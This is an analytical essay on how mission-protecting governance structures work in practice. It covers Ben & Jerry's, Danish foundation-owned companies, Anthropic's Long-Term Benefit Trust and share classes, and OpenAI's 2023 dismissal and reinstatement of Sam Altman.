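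The investors' losses are hard to measure. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value over a very short period around the announcement, while Gioino puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure isolates the effect of the dispute. Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and the Business Insider headline that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. Fried and Reiter also count the resignation of Unilever's chief executive among the consequences, but the Reuters headline they cite for it mentions a "GSK debacle", meaning Unilever's failed bid for a drug company's consumer business. Several US states did sell Unilever shares because of the announcement. Gioino puts those sales at almost $1 billion, but a sale transfers shares to another owner and need not destroy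 much value.

The harm to the mission is uncertain too. The directors wanted Ben & Jerry's out of the territory, and the ice cream sold there no longer carries the company's English name. The directors also obtained promises of millions of dollars for Palestinian farmers and human rights groups. Fried and Reiter describe such payments as money extracted for favored recipients, but the directors could reasonably see them as progress. Still, Fried and Reiter are right on the central point, because Zinger went from holding a license that could expire to owning his rights outright.

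The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison with what Unilever would have done without guardians. It would probably have renewed Zinger's license, so the sales would have continued either way, but it might also have closed the Waterbury factory in 2008 and dropped the political campaigns years earlier. To judge whether the guardians served the mission, we would have to make that comparison over all 25 years, and Fried and Reiter concentrate on the last five. Similarly, nobody knows how an ordinary board would have treated safety at OpenAI between 2019 and 2023.

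Another of their arguments may matter more for AI. If only one or two companies have guardians, the others will take up whatever profitable projects the guardians turn down. If the guardians delay a dangerous model for three months and a rival releases an equally dangerous one in the meantime, the delay protects almost nobody. A delay still helps if the company is well ahead of its rivals, or if its tests reveal a danger that the rivals would also want to avoid.

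Fried and Reiter's argument supports a narrower claim than the one they make. Guardians who can forbid something but cannot make anyone cooperate may lose to people who control the money, the staff or the trademarks. That is a good reason to think carefully about what guardians control, but a weaker reason to let investors dismiss them, since the people who defeated the guardians at Ben & Jerry's were acting for investors.

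### When the mission needs the profits

Many companies have owners that exist for a purpose. Most of these companies avoid this kind of conflict, either because the owner's purpose depends on the company's profits or because the company has no outside investors.

| Company | Who holds most of the votes | Outside investors | What the profits support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey | A charitable trust, with about 80% | Yes | A school and its students |
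| Novo Nordisk | The Novo Nordisk Foundation | Yes | Medical research and other charitable work |
| Patagonia | A purpose trust, with all of them | No | A nonprofit that holds all the nonvoting shares |
| Bosch | An industrial trust, with 93% | No | A foundation that holds about 94% of the equity |

The Hershey trustees must keep money flowing from the chocolate company to the school, so their interests usually match those of other stockholders. They can diverge, as in 2002, when Pennsylvania's attorney general helped block a sale of the company. Still, the trustees rarely have to choose between mission and profit, while directors of the OpenAI Foundation may have to whenever a profitable model is also dangerous.

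Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, is a closer comparison because its foundation has a written list of aims. The first is to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, and the others are to support medical research, diabetes hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Fried and Reiter argue that keeping control achieves the first aim and that the others all depend on money from the company, so conflict between the foundation and other investors should be minor.

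In 2025 the foundation used its control to change Novo Nordisk's board. The company had been losing ground to the American company Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs. Its board wanted to bring in some new members while keeping others for continuity, but the foundation wanted a much larger change. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors announced that they would step down. Shareholders elected the foundation's candidates in November, with the foundation casting about three-quarters of the votes, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became chair of the company.

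This confrontation was more dramatic than "minor" suggests, but it fits Fried and Reiter's account better than it might seem. The foundation replaced the directors because it thought they had responded too slowly to the market. It did not accuse them of neglecting patients or science for profit. The episode shows that a foundation with the votes can quickly change who runs a company, but it gives little evidence of whether one would do so to protect a mission that loses money.

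Patagonia and Bosch go further by having no outside investors. In 2022 the family that owned Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, gave the voting shares to a trust and the rest to a nonprofit, and kept a role in guiding both. At Bosch, the German engineering group, trustees hold 93% of the votes and the founder's descendants hold the other 7%. If the trustees of either company decide to give up some profit, there are no outside investors to sell shares in protest or campaign to replace them.

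An AI developer could copy this structure only if it didn't need investors' money. OpenAI tried to do without investors for its first few years and gave up when it expected to need billions of dollars. A clothing company can grow from its own profits, but training the most advanced models costs far more than developers earn in their early years.

### Evidence on foundation-owned companies

The best evidence comes from Denmark, where foundations control many large companies, including the brewer Carlsberg. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied these companies for decades. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), he and three colleagues compared them with other Danish companies. The foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Earlier studies had found them about as profitable as companies with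 ordinary investors, which surprised economists who expected companies to do worse when no owner stood to gain from running them well.

These comparisons can't show that foundations cause the difference. A founder is more likely to leave a company to a foundation if the company is already solid and profitable, and such companies tend to last anyway.

Henry Hansmann and Thomsen avoided part of this problem by comparing foundation-owned companies with one another. Using data on more than a hundred Danish companies from 2003 to 2008, they measured how separate each foundation's leadership was from the company's, which they called "managerial distance". Companies with greater distance performed better financially. Hansmann and Thomsen suggested that a foundation board that is separate from the company sees it more as an outside owner would and judges its managers by their results.

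Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If the Danish pattern held there, the overlap would hurt the company's performance as well as oversight of its mission. But the study was about profitability, which a foundation board can see in the company's accounts. Distance between the boards might help less with a mission to benefit humanity, because no accounts show whether a company is achieving it.

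The Danish evidence therefore shows that a company need not decline when the people in charge don't own it. But nearly all these foundations do better when their companies make more money, so the evidence doesn't show whether guardians would put a mission ahead of profit, which is the main worry for AI companies.

### DeepMind's attempt to get a guardian

DeepMind's founders wanted an independent body too. Google bought the company in 2014 and reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal, but it never announced the board's members. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had since spent years negotiating for more autonomy. One proposal was an independent legal structure like those nonprofits use. The leaders argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google rejected the idea, and DeepMind's leaders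 told staff in 2021 that the talks were over.

Google had reasons to refuse. It had paid for DeepMind's research for years, and a separate body could have kept it from using the results. Unilever took a similar risk in 2000 to acquire Ben & Jerry's. But DeepMind's founders were still negotiating long after they had sold their company, when Google no longer needed their agreement.

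## Anthropic's trust, founders and employees

Anthropic's founders, unlike DeepMind's, had no parent company to persuade, and they set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) themselves. They also kept considerable power outside the trust. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it divided the votes among the trustees, the seven co-founders, the employees and the other stockholders. No group alone can decide every question about the mission.

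### Five classes of stock

In most companies, a share carries both a claim on the profits and a vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes a structure that separates the two.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The LTBT | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
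| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | The other 49.9% | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders have enough votes to win the general stockholder vote by themselves. That vote decides most stockholder matters, including three of the board seats. But as Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the founders can't elect the whole board, because the trust fills the other four seats under separate rights.

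Public investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had warned them that they generally could not affect the outcome of any stockholder vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Founders usually lose control as a company sells more stock, but new shares can't reduce the Anthropic founders' 50.1% of the vote. Without supervoting shares, the founders would have been easy to outvote, since Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company before the listing (The Next Web, *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*). Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the new voting structure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

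### How the trustees are chosen and what they may do

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. They must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee in advance but, according to Zinner, do not need its consent. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals.

The four trustees in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, was no longer a trustee, though Anthropic (2026) had announced his appointment in January. With that much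 turnover, few trustees will remember why the trust took a particular view of the mission a few years earlier.

Anthropic says it has arranged the trust to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic expressly denies in its S-1 that the trust or its trustees have authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can advise the company, but their main power is choosing directors.

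### When the trust, the founders and management disagree

Suppose Anthropic's management wants to release a new model now, and the trustees think the mission requires three more months of tests. The trustees cannot order a delay, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could. They can advise the board to wait, and if it refuses, they can replace the four Class T directors. The new majority could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. But the trustees would first have to find four people willing to serve, and the company could release the model before they did.

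Before the listing, Anthropic's charter required it to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the pseudonymous writer loops presumes that the notice is meant to let the trust use its directors to stop actions it dislikes. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), went further and described the trust as able to block important decisions. Since the trustees have no authority over strategy, any such power probably works through the board too.

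If the founders side with management, the trust's four-to-three majority on the board is less secure than it looks. The trust can fill one of its four seats only with the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control. Directors are also free to disagree with the trustees who elected them, because they owe their duties to the company. In early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its seats, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, so the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so a single vacancy could have let Amodei, the chief executive, decide a contested case against every director the trust had chosen. If the empty seat were the one that needs the committee's consent, the founders could prolong the vacancy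 by refusing.

The trust's choices influence safety questions. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names Narasimhan and Liddell as the members of the board's safety and risk committee. According to the same report, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the trust elects most of the board, so it does not need a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee that receives notice of new trustees.

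Founders and management are less likely to oppose each other, since the chief executive and the president are both founders. But a majority of the seven founders decides how to cast the Class F vote, so four of them could refuse to re-elect the Amodeis to the board over the objections of the other three. They could not dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, because only the board can do that. If the founders cannot reach a majority, which would require at least one of the seven to abstain or leave, the Class F share is generally voted in the same proportions as the Class A shares, and public investors then decide.

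The founders' share ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board will then split into three groups serving three-year terms, so stockholders can replace only about a third of the seats they control in a typical year. The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as the Class F share lasts and the trust to run it afterwards.

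### The votes that can change or end the trust's powers

A body that chooses directors is a weak check on people who can abolish it. Anthropic has had more than one set of rules about abolishing such a body, in different documents.

The certificate of incorporation protects the trust fairly well. Before the listing, the Class T share could become ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several other classes. According to loops, nothing in that certificate allowed other stockholders to override the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examines an older version, under which stockholders could give their approval in either of two ways. One required, among other things, 75% of the voting power of most of the preferred stock, the kind private investors usually hold. The other required 85% of the general vote, excluding the trust's share.

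Under Delaware's corporation statute, the board must propose an amendment to the company's certificate before stockholders can approve it. If the change would harm the special rights of one class of stock, that class votes separately. The trust holds the only Class T share, so it could refuse an amendment that took away its right to elect directors. The founders also could not rewrite the company's purpose alone. Their 50.1% would normally be enough to win the stockholder vote, but directors elected by the trust could stop the board from proposing the change.

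The trust agreement is less protective. Morley and colleagues explain that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. They say the required majority grows over time because the company will have more experience of the trust and because a firm commitment will matter more as the company's technology becomes more powerful. Fried and Reiter welcomed the stockholders' power in May 2026, when they described how a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

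The listing changed who can form such a majority. If the trust agreement counts votes, investors can no longer reach even half without the founders, because all the Class A shares together carry 49.9%. If the threshold were 85% of the general vote, as in the old certificate, the founders would supply 50.1 percentage points and would need about 70% of the Class A stock to supply the other 34.9.

However, the founders may have an easier way to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that they can do so together with the employees. The employees' Class E shares exist for a few matters of this kind, and Popular AI describes them as votes on "specified protections". If Mowshowitz is right, the power Fried and Reiter wanted investors to have now belongs mainly to the people who work at the company.

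| Attempt to limit the trust | Whose agreement it takes |
|---|---|
| Turn the Class T share into ordinary stock (certificate before the listing) | The trustees and supermajorities of several classes |
| Amend the certificate to remove the trust's rights (default Delaware rule) | The board, a majority of the general vote and the trustees |
| Change the trust without its consent (trust agreement, as described in 2023) | A supermajority of stockholders that grows over time |
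| Overrule the trust after the listing (Mowshowitz's reading) | The founders and the employees |

Anthropic has also prepared for the possibility that the Class T share ends up with someone who is not committed to its mission. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. This gives some protection, but a new holder could choose directors who interpret that purpose differently.

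### Who can enforce a purpose trust

Trustees can neglect a trust as well as exceed their powers. A trust for a non-charitable purpose has no beneficiaries or attorney general to complain, so judges traditionally refused to uphold most such trusts.

Delaware has solved the problem by statute. Section 3556 of title 12 of its code allows a trust for a declared purpose that is not charitable, even if it has no definite beneficiary, as long as the purpose is not impossible to achieve. The document that creates the trust can name someone to enforce it, so the people who set up the trust can choose a friendly enforcer. If the document names nobody, the Court of Chancery can appoint someone.

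The power to enforce the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) belongs to Anthropic and its large, long-standing stockholders, but neither is well suited to using it. Anthropic acts through its board, so directors whom the trustees can dismiss would help decide whether to sue the trustees. Stockholders are more independent, but they are more likely to complain that the trustees cared too much about humanity than too little.

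People who bought their shares in November will have to wait before they qualify to enforce the trust, which should deter anyone who hopes to buy a large stake and immediately sue over lost profits. Amazon and Google may be in a stronger position. Zinner reports that they hold 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, before a small dilution. Their Class N shares have no general vote and can't be used to elect directors, but the right to enforce the trust depends on the size of a stockholder's stake, so the two companies might still be able to take the trustees to court.

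### The decision to drop the pause commitment

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which described the safeguards it would need as its models became more dangerous. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the policy's central promise, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models get ahead of the safeguards. In the same article, a longtime critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Ulysses sailing past the sirens.

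In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the others would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It has kept to that position. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

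This case was contested, and Anthropic's certificate of incorporation supports two readings of the mission. Someone who accepts the mission could think that a safety-minded company helps humanity most by staying at the frontier, where it can study the best models and influence the rules. Someone else could think that "responsibly" means a company should not build what it cannot make safe, whatever its rivals do.

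The board had the authority to choose between them. Under the policy in force until then, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the LTBT. The trustees could give their opinion but could not block a change. Their only formal way to resist was to change the board, and they were badly placed to do so. Zinner dates the trust's right to elect four directors to that same month, and Narasimhan, one of its choices, did not join until April. The trustees may also have agreed with the decision, since their role does not oblige them to prefer caution, but they were only consulted, so there is no vote to show what they thought.

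The comparison with Ulysses is too generous to Anthropic. Ulysses ordered his crew to ignore him until the ship was past the sirens, but Anthropic's board could lift the company's rule whenever it found a good enough reason. The reason it found was competition from rivals, which anyone could have predicted in 2023. A rule that only the trustees could lift would have been a closer match. The trust does have some role in overseeing safety policy. *The Filing* (thesythesis.ai) reports that the trust can request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, which gives the trustees better information but no veto.

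Critics raised the February decision again just before Anthropic's shares began trading. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers cited the decision. By November 24 they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

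Anthropic's own filing gives some support to the accusation about racing. Mowshowitz describes the core of the company's business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. The signatures are weaker evidence that the board misread the mission, because the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and they would hardly agree on what Anthropic should have done instead. The statement also gave them no way to change the policy, since only the board can do that and its members are chosen only by the trustees and founders.

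### Arguments about the design

Supporters can point out that the structure does what its designers mainly wanted, which was to keep investors from choosing who interprets the mission. If Anthropic delayed a model for three months and its share price halved, stockholders could sell their shares but could not replace any director against the founders' and trustees' wishes. Unilever's investors never had to accept a comparable limit at Ben & Jerry's, which was a tiny part of the business.

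The structure also divides power among people with different interests. The founders know the technology but have a lot of money at stake, while the trustees have no financial stake but depend on others for technical knowledge. Four founders have to agree before they can use their 50.1%, and even then they can't elect a majority of the directors. If the trustees became reckless or stopped paying attention, the founders and employees could apparently override them. On this view, an override is a sensible precaution for an arrangement that Morley and colleagues themselves call a modest experiment.

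But investors can put pressure on a company without voting. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, and about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Some of its suppliers are also stockholders and lenders. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google could make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. A director might therefore hesitate to delay a profitable model even though no investor could vote against her. The share sales left Anthropic with about $117 billion, so the danger isn't immediate, and Zinner rightly notes that these contractual rights don't prove that any supplier has used them. Pressure can also come from outside the market. *The Filing* argues that the Pentagon compromised Anthropic's mission before Wall Street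 could.

Trustees pick their own successors, which keeps investors and politicians out but also lets a mistaken view of the mission pass from one group to the next. The OpenAI Foundation's board has a similar weakness. Mowshowitz complains that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. The current trustees' careers mostly support this, but their job is to choose directors, and a former central banker may be good at that. The objection matters more in a case like the release dispute, where trustees would have to judge whether the directors had misunderstood the risk before deciding whether to replace them.

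Outsiders also have trouble checking how much power the trustees have. When loops wrote in October 2026, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public, and the voting agreement might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Two weeks later the Wall Street Journal was still describing terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Without those terms, a critic who sees the trustees do nothing cannot tell whether they are satisfied or powerless. Publishing both agreements would do Anthropic little harm and let people judge the trust by what it could have done.

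The most serious objection is to the founders' power. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) quotes Anthropic's justification that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may well be, but they are also judging their own company. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offering price. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would still leave each of them with about $4 billion. Giving shares away would not necessarily reduce their influence, because the Class F vote does not depend on how many shares a founder keeps, and Rijo reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

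The advantage of this arrangement is that founders who give away most of their wealth keep their votes and have less to gain from a profitable misreading of the mission. But the trust was supposed to let people with nothing to gain decide what the mission requires. If the founders and employees can overrule it, the trust protects the mission far better against investors than against the people who run the company. The trust will matter most after the founders leave, when today's trustees will have chosen, directly or through their successors, the trustees who pick most of the board.

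## Executives and staff

Executives and employees can shape what a mission means without having a vote. In November 2023, OpenAI's ordinary employees had no say in who sat on the nonprofit's board, yet within five days they helped reverse its decision to fire Sam Altman as CEO. The board had formal authority but turned out to lack effective authority, which is the ability to make a decision last.

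### How a board can lose control without losing any rights

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from economics. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, asked why people with the right to decide so often let their subordinates do it. In their model, a superior (such as a board) and a subordinate (such as a chief executive) must pick one of several projects. Neither knows at first which is best, but each can work to find out. If the board learns the answer, it picks its own favorite. If neither learns it, they do nothing. If only the executive learns it, the board does best to accept the executive's proposal, because it might choose something much worse by itself. The executive then has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

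Let E be the chance that the board informs itself and e the chance that the executive does. Let α be the share of the best possible result that the board gets when the executive's preferred option goes ahead. Not counting the effort it spends informing itself, the board can expect E + (1 − E)eα of the best possible result. The numbers below are invented, with α set at one half.

| Board informs itself (E) | Executive informs himself (e) | Board's choice prevails | Executive's choice prevails | Board's expected result |
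|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 20% | 72% | 56% |
| 60% | 90% | 60% | 36% | 78% |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 28% | 44% |

The board in the first row can always overrule the executive, but the executive still gets his way 72% of the time. The board in the second row benefits from better information. Aghion and Tirole emphasize that an executive who expects interference does less work, so a board that checks only a little more can end up worse off, as the third row shows.

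Boards also lose real authority when they have too much to supervise or too little time. Aghion and Tirole mention directors who see the annual report only after it is finished and can do little except approve it. A director who first hears about a new model in the week of its release is in much the same position. Executives whose aims differ from the board's may also tell it less, since a well-informed board might overrule them.

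The model only partly fits decisions about a mission. In the model, a board that does enough work finds out which project it prefers, but in a contested case directors could read every test result and still disagree. The main version also gives the subordinate no reason to quit. Aghion and Tirole note that this changes if the superior's choice could badly hurt the subordinate, and many of OpenAI's employees thought their board had made such a choice.

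### Why executives interpret the mission first

Executives interpret the mission long before a board votes, when they decide which models to train, which tests to run and whether to bring a question to the directors. In the release dispute, the chief executive could leave out the option of restricted access and ask the board to choose only between releasing the model now and waiting three months.

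Executives also write the policies that turn the mission into daily instructions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer proposed the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy that the board then approved. An engineer who wants to know whether a test result is acceptable will check a policy like that rather than the certificate of incorporation, and for most decisions nobody consults any other interpretation of the mission.

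Executives and staff have the most influence through their control of information. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board in 2023, said in 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information from the directors, misrepresented events and sometimes lied outright. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people there expected it to matter so much, so that example is weaker than it sounds. PYMNTS reported a more serious charge from the same interview, that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If that is true, the directors could not have judged whether a release served the mission.

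### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. It said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications", as quoted by Entrepreneur, and gave the public almost no details. Four directors made the decision. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, and the other three, Toner, Adam D'Angelo and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, did not work for the company. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit in solidarity with Altman.

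The two sides spent the weekend negotiating over Altman's possible return. The board then replaced its interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but had no seat on its board. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research division to run. Microsoft also assured OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for all of them.

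In a letter published on Monday, employees told the directors that they could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees", and threatened to join Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Fortune (2023) reported more than 500 signatures from a staff of about 700. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever also signed, and now said he had never meant to harm OpenAI.

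Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Taylor (2023), the new chair, wrote that he intended to step away once the board had completed its transitional tasks, but he was still chair in 2026. The employees did not get everything they had asked for, because D'Angelo, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, kept his seat, and Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

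### Whether destroying OpenAI could serve its mission

In their letter, the employees also accused the board of telling OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", according to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Sutskever attributed the remark to Toner when Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath in October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he recalls the executives warning that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which they thought inconsistent with its mission, and Toner replying that it would be consistent.

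The wording of OpenAI's mission supports Toner. OpenAI exists to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, whoever builds it, so its directors could in principle conclude that humanity would be better off without the company. A hospital that exists to treat patients, by contrast, fails at its purpose when it closes.

It is much less clear that OpenAI's directors should have concluded in November 2023 that letting the company collapse would serve its mission. Most of its researchers would probably have carried on with the same work at Microsoft, without a charity supervising them. A director who worried about unsafe AGI would have had to explain why that was better than keeping Altman.

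According to Marketing AI Institute, Sutskever testified that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger just after Altman's dismissal. It would probably have put Dario Amodei in charge, but the talks soon failed because of practical obstacles. Sutskever said Toner had suggested the merger, and she disputed his account. A merger would have resembled the Charter's promise to assist a careful rival, but the directors would still have needed OpenAI's researchers to accept it.

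### What later testimony added

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in spring 2026. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying," RTÉ reports. Toner said Sutskever's concerns were a starting point for the decision (The Journal, *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*). Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman answered that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

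The directors therefore had much longer to prepare than the sudden announcement suggested, but they still had no explanation ready for the people whose cooperation they needed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the court that he never got a clear account of what Altman had been less than candid about. He called the board's conduct "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

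The evidence conflicts on whether safety was a reason for the directors' decision. Fried and Reiter believe the directors acted at least partly because they thought the mission demanded it. But Taylor said an independent review had found that the decision "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. OpenAI gave his statement to the podcast on which Toner spoke, and PYMNTS quoted it. The new board commissioned the review and published only a summary. The two accounts may be compatible, because directors who cannot trust what a chief executive tells them cannot supervise safety either. On that reading, the directors were deciding whom they could rely on and had not reached a view on a contested question such as when to release a model.

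### Three explanations of the employees' power

The employees said they were defending the mission. Some probably were, since OpenAI had used it to recruit many of them. Sutskever once turned down a $6 million salary at Google to join, according to ABC7 News. However, the signers took no position in their letter on safety, access or the pace of research. They also threatened to move to Microsoft, which had never promised to put humanity ahead of its stockholders. They could reasonably have thought that keeping the team together mattered more than which company employed it, but that argument concerns their colleagues as much as humanity.

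Money is the second explanation. Employees expected to sell some of their equity to outside investors, and the dismissal endangered the sale. It went ahead in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. At the trial, Joshua Achiam, a longtime employee, confirmed that his stake was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026), and Sutskever put his at about $7 billion. These are 2026 values, but employees in 2023 already had good reason to expect a fortune. Leaving for Microsoft would have meant losing much of it, which makes the threat to leave seem costly. But Microsoft had promised to match their pay, and they wouldn't have to leave if the threat worked.

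The third explanation is loyalty to Altman, or fear of what would happen without him. Toner later said that employees heard of only two possible outcomes, Altman's return with a new board or the end of OpenAI, and that many were afraid to oppose him. She had an obvious interest in that explanation, but it is more believable because Sutskever, who had collected the evidence against Altman, and Murati, who had complained about his honesty, both signed a letter demanding his return.

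Fear of collapse probably best explains the near unanimity, because it does not require the signers to have shared a motive. An employee who expected most colleagues to leave had little reason to stay, since an empty company could not carry out the mission and its equity would be worthless. Each new signature made collapse without Altman more likely and gave the remaining employees another reason to sign. Equity may explain why so many signed early, but nobody has published a comparison of employees who had a lot of it with recent hires who had little.

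The board could have weakened this effect by explaining itself. Without the directors' evidence, an employee who cared only about the mission had almost nothing to weigh against the risk of losing the whole organization.

### Amoral drift

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, emphasizes money. It takes the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it in 2017 for the way public companies shed their social commitments. In their account, a bidder offers to buy a company that avoids pollution, planning to make it dirtier and more profitable. Many stockholders would prefer it to stay clean. But because each owns too few shares to affect the outcome, each feels little responsibility for it and sells at the higher price. Directors who foresee this make the company dirtier themselves to avoid a takeover.

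The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no scattered public stockholders when it appeared, had guarded against the wrong people. Their structures kept ordinary investors weak, but the companies paid employees and technology suppliers in equity, which turned them into "superstakeholders". Investors who dislike a decision can usually only sell or complain, while employees and suppliers can withhold labor or technology that the company cannot work without. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be practically paralyzed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

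This explains how people with no formal authority defeated a board that answered to no stockholders. It also suggests that voting rules give a mission only limited protection. A startup pays scarce researchers in equity because it lacks the cash, so it cannot easily remove the incentive that equity creates.

The chapter's evidence is weaker than its theory, and it calls its own account of what happened at OpenAI speculative. It also overstates the gain in employees' equity as "nearly 300%", when a rise from $29 billion to $80 billion is about 176%. More importantly, the crisis was about who should run the company, and nobody had asked the employees to choose between a safer product and a more profitable one. Employees with equity may also have other aims, and their power to leave could protect a mission if enough of them cared about it. The theory would be easier to test if employees had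 blocked a delay that threatened the value of their shares.

### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

Anthropic's executives have also stuck to their interpretation of the mission when doing so was expensive. In February 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic already worked with the military and wanted to continue, but it refused to lift its limits on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without a person involved, and that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

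President Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

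This case was also contested. Anthropic's certificate mentions neither weapons nor surveillance. Someone who accepts Anthropic's mission could argue that an elected government rather than a company should decide which lawful uses of AI are good for the public. Amodei's limits were also fairly narrow. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes how companies that once broadly prohibited military work, including Anthropic, had begun to seek it.

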